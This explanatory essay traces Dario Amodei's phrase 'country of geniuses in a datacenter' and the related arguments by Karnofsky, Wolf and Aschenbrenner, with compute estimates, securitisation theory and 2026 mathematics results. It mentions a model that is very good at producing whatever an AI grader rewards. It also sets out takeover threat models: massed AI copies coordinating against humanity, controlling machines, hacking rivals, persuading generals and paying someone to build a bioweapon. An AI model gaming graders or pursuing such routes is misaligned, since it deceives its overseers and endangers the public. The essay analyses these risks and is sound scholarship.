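# The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as a national security image of AI risk

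## What the phrase means and where it comes from

"Country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a phrase for a future AI system that outperforms leading human experts in most fields and runs as millions of copies at once. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, coined it in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how much good AI could do if its risks stay under control. By 2025 he was comparing the same kind of system to a new state on the world stage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he presented the country as a danger and asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that it has appeared. He supposed that a competent official would report something like "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

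Fortune (2026) opened its report with that line but left out the imaginary official, and remarked that Amodei had not said which threat of a century ago he meant. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the new essay as a sequel to the hopeful one, written to jar readers.

Amodei copied his 2024 definition into the 2026 essay almost word for word. The tone changed because he asked a different question about the same technology.

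### Powerful AI, property by property

Amodei calls the system "powerful AI". He dislikes the more common term AGI (artificial general intelligence) because he finds it vague and associated with hype. He pictures the system as similar to the large language models of 2024, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but says it could have a different design or consist of several interacting models.

The system has to be more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and engineering. Amodei's examples are proving unproved theorems, writing very good novels, and building difficult software from scratch. By intelligence he means a general ability to solve problems, though he concedes in a footnote that researchers disagree about whether such an ability exists. This disagreement matters because, if intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, a system may be far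 better than any laureate at mathematics but mediocre at judging people, and the word "genius" doesn't specify which skill a given worry depends on.

Powerful AI can do more than talk to people, because it has every interface a remote worker has: text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments, and give instructions to humans or take them. It can also work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to, as a good employee would.

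The AI that Amodei describes has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and he thinks it could in theory design robots for its own use. This matters to the security argument because Amodei names the lack of a body as the best objection to the claim that such a system could take over the world, and a large part of his answer is that it could control physical machines.

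The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based that speed on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Bigger models run slower and better chips run faster, and he judged that the two effects had roughly cancelled out. But the estimate only covers how fast a model reads and writes. A hard problem may need hundreds of pages of written working before the model reaches an answer, in which case its lead over a human shrinks. Amodei acknowledges that slow software and slow physical processes would also hold the copies back.

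The copies can work on unrelated jobs or together on one, as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work. Amodei then sums up the list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a bit of a jump, because every earlier human comparison is to people at work (a remote worker, an employee, a team), and the same properties would describe an enormous company just as well.

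### Why there would be so many copies

A developer can run millions of copies of a model because training it takes far more chips than running one copy. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, using a vast number of specialised chips (GPUs) working together. The finished weights are a file, which the developer can load onto a much smaller set of chips to run a copy of the model. It can run as many copies as it has chips for, and once training ends, it can use the whole training cluster to run them.

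Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, calls this "train once, deploy many". By its rough estimate, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, while running one instance takes a few dozen. People's skills can't be copied this way, so a second surgeon needs as many years of medical school as the first.

Dividing those figures, however, gives about a thousand instances, far fewer than millions. Much of the gap comes from different ways of counting instances. A model running on a few dozen GPUs can serve many users at once, so one of Epoch AI's instances may do the work of many of Amodei's. Developers also have more chips than a single training run uses. Epoch AI examined research spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs used only a small share of the computing at all three.

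The data centers are also growing. Amodei tied his figure of millions of copies to the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, 23 times a month. Lee expected a site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. The expected growth, roughly tenfold, is consistent with Amodei's projection but doesn't confirm it, since the number of copies also depends on how much computing each one uses.

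### The argument from numbers

The idea that AIs could be dangerous because there are so many of them is older than the phrase. Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, argued this in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He has since joined Anthropic, where, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he works on the company's policy for handling the risks of more capable models.

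Earlier writers, especially Nick Bostrom, had mostly worried about a machine far smarter than any human that could invent new weapons or manipulate whole populations. Karnofsky argues that AI could be dangerous even if it can only do what a person working remotely can do. Such a system costs far more to train than to run, so whoever trains the first one can immediately run an enormous number of copies. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and research how to run more copies on each chip, so their number would grow quickly. He thinks that if the copies became about as numerous as humans and coordinated against humanity, humanity could lose. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, which is very close to the image of a country of geniuses in a datacenter.

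His arithmetic is simple enough to follow. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ of them per second to run. Both figures sit within the range of a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the brain. Then

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years,

which is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and somewhere between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population.

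Karnofsky deliberately set aside whether AI systems would ever want to attack anyone and argued only that they could win if they did. His argument also didn't depend on AIs being geniuses. When Wiblin and Harris (2023) interviewed him a year later, the title of *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* still included the words "even if they're no smarter than humans". Amodei's country adds superior intelligence and faster thinking to Karnofsky's numbers, which makes it more alarming but also gives a sceptic more to doubt.

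The size of the population is less settled than the word "millions" suggests. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress, Dean (2025) expected a leading company to be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. That would equal the thinking time of 50 million people.

Epoch AI took a different approach in October 2025 and estimated GPT-5's output in person-equivalents, where one person-equivalent is the amount of thinking one human worker does in the same time. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of that period, was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would match that of 80 million workers. But a model may need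 more tokens than a person for the same job, so Epoch AI also looked at software tasks with known human completion times. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for each hour of human work on those tasks, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000, the population of a mid-sized city, to around 300 million, nearly that of the United States. The estimate applied only to tasks that AI could already do.

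Much of the uncertainty comes from how long a model needs to "think". Since late 2024, developers have got better answers by using more computing on each question, which leaves less for other questions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) applies this to Amodei's millions of copies. If a model needs 100 times more computing per task to reach a given level of ability, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, or the same number a hundred times more slowly. In the second case, the geniuses might think more slowly than people do.

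In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much labor the first expert-level AI could supply. Suppose a developer has $15 million worth of computing per hour, a top expert costs $300 an hour, and the first AI to match that expert costs ten times as much. The developer could then run the equivalent of 5,000 experts at a time. Because AI works around the clock, Greenblatt multiplied by four to get 20,000 human equivalents, about the population of a town. Even if efficiency improved fiftyfold in a year, it would take about that year to reach a million, but he expected the shortage to be brief and thought it might plausibly end within three months. If he is right, the country image fits the situation some months after the first such system appears better than it fits the first day, and a government would have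 those months to notice.

### How an analogy carries features across

An analogy matches some parts of a familiar thing to parts of an unfamiliar one and leads people to infer the rest. Those inferences make analogies useful, but they can also be wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of how such comparisons affect policy, lists 55 analogies for AI, including an alien, a nuclear weapon and a substitute for labour, but not a country.

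The choice of comparison can have practical effects. In a 2011 experiment that the Institute for Law & AI reviews, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" recommended policing and punishment, while people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures resembling public health, though a smaller majority of them still favored law and order. The effects on institutions can last longer. The US military spent over a decade treating the internet as a "space", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea and air, and this view helped bring about US Cyber Command.

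A comparison can mislead by leaving out an important trait of the thing it describes or by suggesting one that the thing lacks. Amodei's definition supports matching the country's population to the model's instances and its people's genius to the model's ability. But a country also has a government, borders and interests of its own, which the definition doesn't mention. If Amodei had written "a company of geniuses", readers would probably have thought first of owners, customers and antitrust law.

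### Securitisation

In international relations theory, securitisation is the process by which a speaker persuades an audience that an issue is an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in 1998 in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The speaker is usually a person or institution with authority, such as a national leader. The thing whose survival is supposedly at stake is often a state, but it can also be an economy or a society's identity. The audience may be the public, a legislature or a circle of officials. Exceptional measures are steps that ordinary politics would not permit, such as emergency powers or the use of force.

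A securitising move succeeds only if its audience accepts it. The theory includes no test of whether the threat is real, and audiences can accept a false alarm or ignore a true one. Acceptance also corresponds poorly to actual harm. Road accidents killed about 150,000 people a year in 56 countries, while terrorism killed an average of about 5,300 a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004, yet governments treated terrorism as the emergency. Calling a statement a securitising move therefore does not imply that it is false.

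Most theorists are suspicious of the process, because an issue that officials handle as an emergency tends to escape normal scrutiny. Some people still want it for problems they think governments neglect. Anatol Lieven has argued for treating climate change as a security threat, partly because conservatives who distrust other experts tend to respect military officers. He accepts that states can overreact once they see an issue this way, as he thinks they did in the war on terror.

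## The 2024 essay that used the image for AI's benefits

Amodei coined the phrase in *Machines of Loving Grace* to describe AI's potential benefits, so he was not making a securitising move. The company he ran talked mostly about AI's dangers, and he thought people also needed something to hope for. The geniuses in the essay are a scientific workforce. His main prediction is that they could make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or could take much longer.

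Amodei guesses that the truth about how much a country of geniuses would help is a messy mixture that varies from task to task, so he needs a way to work it out for any particular task. He rejects two other views. Some people expect a "Singularity", in which a superior intelligence builds on itself and solves every scientific and engineering problem within days. Others think progress depends so heavily on real-world data and social factors that smarter-than-human AI would add very little.

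### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return to something is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Suppose it has 100 planes and 80 pilots. One more pilot puts one more plane in the air. Once it has 100 pilots, another one adds nothing until it gets another plane.

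Amodei proposes treating intelligence the same way. For each task, he asks how much being smarter helps, how soon it helps, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He names five things that could run short.

An AI that thinks 100 times faster than a biologist still has to wait for physical processes. Bacteria and other cells take days or weeks to grow in a dish, animal experiments take months, and studies of people can take years or decades. These delays also limit how fast an AI can learn from experiments.

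Data may be missing or poor, and intelligence cannot fully make up for what was never recorded. Amodei used to collect large-scale measurements of the proteins in biological samples, and he recalls that they left out a lot, including which types of cell the proteins came from, which part of the cell, and at what stage of its growth.

Some systems are so complex that nobody can predict them far ahead. In a chaotic system, small errors in measurement grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, a forecaster who starts with measurements a thousand times more precise gains only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Even an enormous advantage in computing therefore improves foresight only slightly.

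Legal requirements for clinical trials, people's slowness to change their habits, and the behavior of governments are also obstacles. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect these constraints even where they are inefficient. That is reasonable in an essay about things going right, but this limit then depends partly on the AI's conduct, and a hostile system, or one working for a hostile government, would not wait for ethics approval.

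Physical law is the only limit he calls absolute. The others can loosen with time, because intelligence can work on the obstacles themselves. Researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, or build a bigger particle accelerator to collect the missing data, or make trials faster. Amodei expects other factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first, and expects it to find more and more ways around them. (By the time of his 2026 essay, these limits had faded into the background.)

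The concept of marginal returns to intelligence is useful because it replaces a vague dispute about how powerful AI will be with questions about particular tasks. Nobody has measured those returns in biology, though, and Amodei presents his figures as guesses.

### One biological discovery, worked through

Amodei describes powerful AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments and oversees them much as a senior scientist oversees graduate students. Many biologists doubted in 2024 that AI would transform their field, and said it could analyse data but not produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they have the wrong kind of AI in mind.

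He thinks over half of all progress in biology comes from about one discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or to intervene in them precisely.

Amodei's main example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. He writes that people had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could repurpose it. He infers that the delay came from a lack of ingenuity, and that a researcher who was better at connecting existing knowledge might have made the discovery many years earlier. He suspects that hundreds of similar discoveries are waiting to be made.

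The history of CRISPR supports Amodei less well than this suggests. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues came across the odd repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, and in 2007 Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues showed by experiment that the system protects bacteria against viruses. In 2012, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues proposed using it to edit genes. For most of those 25 years, biologists didn't know that they had an immune system to repurpose. Smarter scientists might have worked that out sooner, but they would have needed viral gene sequences to compare and time in the laboratory, both of which are on Amodei's list of limits.

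He gives other reasons for thinking that intelligence is scarce. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Successful projects are often small and cheap. He adds that promising work often waits years for support from other scientists, although this seems to count against his argument, since even a brilliant researcher may have to wait for a grant.

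If powerful AI raised the rate of major discoveries from one a year to ten, then 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 of them, as many as human biologists would make in 50 to 100 years. Biology as a whole would advance that far only if the rest of the field kept pace. If major discoveries accounted for half of progress and the other half continued at its old speed, biology would move 5.5 times as fast (half of ten plus half of one), and 5 to 10 years would deliver roughly 28 to 55 years of progress. Amodei avoids this lower figure by claiming that most other progress follows from the major discoveries. That seems plausible for a tool like gene editing, which thousands of laboratories then used, but he gives little argument for it.

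Amodei predicts only a tenfold speedup, even with millions of geniuses available. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These positions are consistent because more geniuses can run more projects at once without making each project shorter. If a discovery needs four rounds of experiments and each round takes six months, it takes two years, whether ten geniuses work on it or ten million. But the ten million can run a vast number of such projects in that time.

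Clinical trials take so long partly because of bureaucracy, but Amodei thinks the main reason is that most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a huge study to tell such a small benefit from chance. In a standard trial, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with ten times the benefit needs about a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He allows about a year per drug.

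Amodei makes the same forecast for neuroscience but is less confident about the economy, where more of the limits come from people and institutions. He doubts that even powerful AI could centrally plan an economy, and he doesn't think governments should hand their economic policy to it. He still hopes for very fast growth in poor countries, because some have become rich before and intelligence seems to help with the decisions involved.

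### Democracies and autocracies

Amodei is least optimistic about politics. He expects AI to improve health more or less by its nature, but sees no strong reason to think that it will favour democracy or peace. In a conflict, unlike in medicine, both sides can use AI. He worries especially about propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats already rely on and which AI is likely to make much more effective.

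His answer is an "entente strategy", which he says roughly follows a paper that the research organisation RAND was about to publish. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its aims. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. The worst adversaries would eventually be isolated, and better off accepting the same terms than fighting a stronger enemy. He thinks that, if all went well, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

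The coalition would also have influence inside autocracies. Amodei imagines everyone carrying an AI that dictators could neither block nor censor and that is as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Milošević government in Serbia. An autocratic government would surely treat such an AI as a threat to national security.

The 2024 essay already made a fairly hawkish security argument, but all the threats in it came from ordinary states. The geniuses were a resource that one side or the other would control. They had no aims of their own, because Amodei had set out to describe a world in which things go right.

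He also doesn't apply his own method to military power. Weapons need factories, testing and trained crews, so the limits that slow medicine should also slow rearmament, and a coalition with a brief lead in AI might lose it before much new equipment reached its forces. A temporary lead could probably be decisive only in hacking and persuasion, which need less hardware.

### Why would AI stop near the human level?

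Readers on an online forum about AI safety thought the forecast was too conservative. They read Amodei as assuming that the country would stay much as he defined it for 5 to 10 years, with AIs only somewhat smarter than the smartest people, and they saw no argument that AI would stop there. They argued that geniuses who can do any kind of research can also do AI research, and might produce successors that are far smarter and far more numerous. One reader added that capable robots alone could speed up laboratory work at least tenfold, which would ease the limit that Amodei relies on most.

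Amodei had answered part of this in a footnote. He expects powerful AI to help build still more powerful AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because intelligence has diminishing marginal returns. For example, if a laboratory is waiting for cells to grow, replacing its geniuses with even smarter ones doesn't make the cells grow faster.

The reply works as long as the other factors stay fixed, but Amodei himself says in his main text that intelligence will find ways around them over time. A much smarter population would presumably do so sooner. The disagreement is about how quickly such a population could get around limits in data, equipment and institutions. The readers suspected that a workforce putting in many times more thought than civilisation has ever spent on any topic would get around most of them. Amodei thinks some delays can't be reduced, and neither side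 had evidence from a workforce that large.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, responds to a related argument, that AI will be weak because many problems become drastically harder to compute as they grow. Part of the response is that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionately large return. This is easiest to see in a contest such as chess, where a player who is slightly better on every move wins most of the games. Decreasing returns are therefore a better reason to be patient about curing diseases than to be calm about conflict, where being ahead matters far more than the size of the lead.

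### Yes-men on servers

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, doubted that the country's population would be geniuses. He wrote in *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025 that if current trends continued, the result would be "a country of yes-men on servers".

He argued partly from his own experience. He had been an excellent student who could predict exam questions, and was then shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book, and he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks people are wrong to imagine Einstein as a scaled-up top student, because a great scientist asks questions that nobody else has thought of or dared to ask, as Copernicus did when everything he had read placed the earth at the centre.

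Wolf and Amodei both thought that a very small number of breakthroughs drive scientific progress (Wolf said one or two a year), and both used CRISPR as an example. Amodei thought smarter people would have made the connection behind it sooner, while Wolf thought it required someone to ask whether a thing with a well-known function could be used for something entirely different. He thought that AI developers were not training for this skill. Their hardest tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, consisted of difficult questions with definite answers, so a model could top them all without this skill, just by being an obedient student.

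Wolf also raised the standard a little by remembering Amodei's phrase as a country of "Einsteins". Amodei described something smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and many laureates won their prizes for solving a hard problem that others had already posed.

Wolf expected AI soon to produce at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians had found, but he said in advance that this would not change his mind. He didn't count "move 37" either, the startling move that helped Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was brilliant, but it solved a problem already set by the rules of Go. He thought the equivalent of Einstein's work would be to invent a game as good as Go or, in mathematics, to connect unrelated fields in a way that opened up a new one. Fortune (2025) reported him making the same comparison that June.

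### Answers and questions in 2026

Results in mathematics soon showed that Wolf had been too cautious in the first half of his prediction, that AI would be good at answers. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by a single agent. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Their work resembled a small country of geniuses working on one problem more closely than any earlier effort had.

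The origin of the idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters for Wolf's argument because a population that finds an approach itself is more like Einstein than one that can finish a proof in four days once somebody has suggested the approach.

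Other results don't depend on that dispute. In September, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics. The signatories criticised AI companies but agreed that models could now solve major open problems in many fields. In October, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ordinary use of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. That rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents for each problem. The model failed on about nine problems in ten, but at that price OpenAI can afford the failures.

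djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counted the solved ones in early December. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a full year was four. The Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, fell on 20 November to Alpöge working with unreleased Claude models.

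The figures don't support the suspicion that AI mostly wins by searching for counterexamples, which takes patience more than insight. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues counted 78 among the 372 results, or 21%.

Wolf had also written in 2025 that language models hadn't produced any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. That was no longer true by October 2026. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses to the release, Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory (a branch of mathematics that studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems). He found this trick in OpenAI's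 solutions to two problems that he says could not be further apart, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". Using a known tool somewhere unexpected is very close to what Wolf admired in CRISPR, although here a human had invented the tool.

These results provide little evidence about who can ask good questions. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and djbinder's ranking covers only problems that people had already posed and discussed. An AI would have scored nothing on either for inventing a valuable new field of mathematics. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician published by Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be, though he concedes that solving problems no longer sets them apart. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, cites the late mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is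 understanding, not theorems by themselves.

Mathematics is also the field where the limits Amodei describes matter least. A proof needs no cell cultures, patients or regulators, and a computer can often check it. By his account, a country of geniuses would succeed there first, so the results of 2026 fit his view but are little evidence about the compressed century in medicine. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expected some uses to come once people understood the clever new ideas in them.

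The best evidence for Wolf comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether models can recognise a promising research proposal in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Baig and colleagues had a Claude model write proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and where the researchers felt strongly confident in their judgements. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

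The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues found that the lowest of the others agreed about 41% of the time, and that nearly all of the others were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Newer models have not clearly improved. Sarah Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reran the test in November on three of them. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's flagship scored below it.

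The contrast with the mathematics is striking, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals addressed different research questions. Baig and colleagues scored agreement with experts, since nobody knows which proposals would have worked. That is a bigger problem for Wolf's argument, because a yes-man who knows what experts like would do well on such a test, while a young Einstein might do badly.

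Wolf's description does fit one detail. When both proposals addressed the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it and too little to whether it was good research, as a straight-A student might when marking an essay. Mowshowitz (2026) made a similar complaint in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wants, and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will reward. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

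By late 2026 AI was doing genius-level work on well-posed problems in mathematics, but it showed little sign of comparable judgement about which problems deserve the effort. This gap is a serious problem for Amodei's forecast about science, though people could fill some of it by choosing the questions themselves. It does much less to reduce the security risk, because a government that wants to break into a rival's networks already knows which problem it wants solved, and obedient problem-solvers would suit it very well. Poor judgement would be more of a handicap to AI geniuses acting on their own, which would have to decide what to attempt.

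## Statements and strategy papers that made massed AI a matter for states

Governments would have obvious military uses for a vast supply of obedient experts. Leopold Aschenbrenner explored this at length in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. He had recently left OpenAI, where he worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The essays appeared four months before Amodei's phrase, but their reasoning is very similar. Aschenbrenner argued that one developer's chips could run an enormous population of expert AIs, and that this population could decide a war.

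### A hundred million researchers

In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argued that AI only had to automate one job, AI research, and that the rest would follow. AI researchers read papers, think of ideas, test them on computers and look at the results, so the work needs no robots or cell cultures. He thought AI could match the best AI researchers by the end of 2027. He expected developers to have tens of millions of GPUs by then, enough to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers day and night, compared with the few hundred at a leading company in 2024.

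Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million researchers assumes that people think at 100 tokens a minute, which he calls a rough estimate. Epoch AI later put the rate at 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 500 a minute, which would reduce his total to 20 million. He says the exact number doesn't matter much, and for his purposes he is right, because 20 million is still tens of thousands of times more than a few hundred.

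A developer could also run fewer copies at higher speed, for example a million at 100 times human speed. Aschenbrenner expects the AI researchers to make themselves more efficient, so that before long there would be 100 million of them, each working at 100 times human speed.

Even so, he predicts only a tenfold acceleration. He measures progress in algorithms by how much less computing a model needs to reach the same ability. That efficiency had been improving about threefold a year, or 100,000-fold over a decade, and he thinks the automated researchers could achieve a decade's gain in a year or less. Amodei later guessed a tenfold speedup for biology. Both men predict far smaller speedups than the number of AI researchers might suggest, because they expect something other than researchers to run short.

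AI research is limited by computing power for experiments, and adding a million times more researchers would not add a million times more chips. Aschenbrenner credits the best version of this objection to his friend James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading companies, and answered that they don't have enough computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that until recently most academics weren't working on language models, and that they don't know what the companies have learned privately. He also thinks that AI systems doing research would waste far fewer experiments, since they could spend the equivalent of months checking the code before each one. This is plausible, but nobody had measured how much computing power such checking would save across a research programme.

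He also considers the objection that ideas get harder to find. He estimates that over four years algorithms became about 100 times more efficient while a leading company's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold gain lets the company run 100 times as many AI researchers, and it needs only ten times as many to achieve the next hundredfold gain, the process can sustain itself. But he attributes all the progress to the staff. The companies' computing power also grew enormously in those years, and some of the improvement must have come from running more and bigger experiments.

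### From research to military power

Aschenbrenner expects this process to end in superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans, running as what he calls a civilisation of billions. This is the closest he comes to Amodei's image. He then supposes that whoever controls this civilisation sets it to work on weapons.

*The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War of 1991 as its main example. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years in AI might amount to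 a similar gap in weapons.

He thinks the advantage could extend even to nuclear deterrence. Better sensors might find submarines that are now almost impossible to detect, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

The Gulf War shows how much a technological lead helps an army that already has the equipment and has trained with it. The coalition had spent decades on both. A country with a billion weapons designers would still have to build what they designed, the same difficulty that Amodei's 2024 strategy faced. Unlike Amodei, Aschenbrenner addresses this. He expects AI to solve robotics, with a delay of a few years at most, and robots then to build the factories. He also suggests that the earliest superintelligence might win by hacking alone, before anyone had built anything. His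 claim that a lead of months could be decisive therefore depends mostly on hacking, since a few months isn't long enough to re-equip an army.

Aschenbrenner also compares superintelligence to Hernán Cortés, who conquered an Aztec empire of several million with about 500 Spaniards. He means to show what better technology and cunning can do against larger numbers. But Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a great many of his opponents. AI without a body would need human help too, and Aschenbrenner imagines it persuading generals and paying someone in bitcoin to make a biological weapon.

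### The government steps in

Aschenbrenner predicts in *IV. The Project* that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He finds it absurd that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence on its own, and compares this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

He thinks the companies might work for the Pentagon, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge in a joint venture with the big cloud providers and the government. He doesn't expect the government simply to seize the companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power.

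Aschenbrenner gives several reasons why the state would have to be involved. Private companies can't keep out Chinese spies, who could copy the finished model. Commercial rivals would find it hard to slow down together if the systems became dangerous. And a chief executive in command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, so Aschenbrenner wants superintelligence under the same kind of constitutional control as the armed forces. He says his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation, though he also calls the government project the only sane option.

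He expects this to happen the way it did with COVID. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending more than a tenth of GDP. The Manhattan Project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began in December 1941. These examples show that a government can move very fast once it is frightened, but they are weaker evidence that it will be frightened in time or about the right thing.

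Aschenbrenner made a clear securitising move when he wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake and expected a wartime mobilisation in response. Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare that the claim that AGI was imminent rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The mathematical results of 2026 bear out Aschenbrenner's prediction that AI would outdo people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026. They don't show whether a government project will follow, and the period he gave for it has barely begun.

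In a footnote, he also noted a problem with his own strategy. If everyone believes the leader will soon be unbeatable, the others have a strong incentive to attack the leader's data centers first. Nine months later, this problem became the central idea of another paper.

### The Paris statement

After governments and AI companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit in February 2025, Anthropic issued a statement calling the summit a missed opportunity. The statement used Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" twice. Anthropic expected AI to resemble "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Amodei had been less definite in his essay four months earlier, where he allowed that powerful AI could take much longer than 2026.

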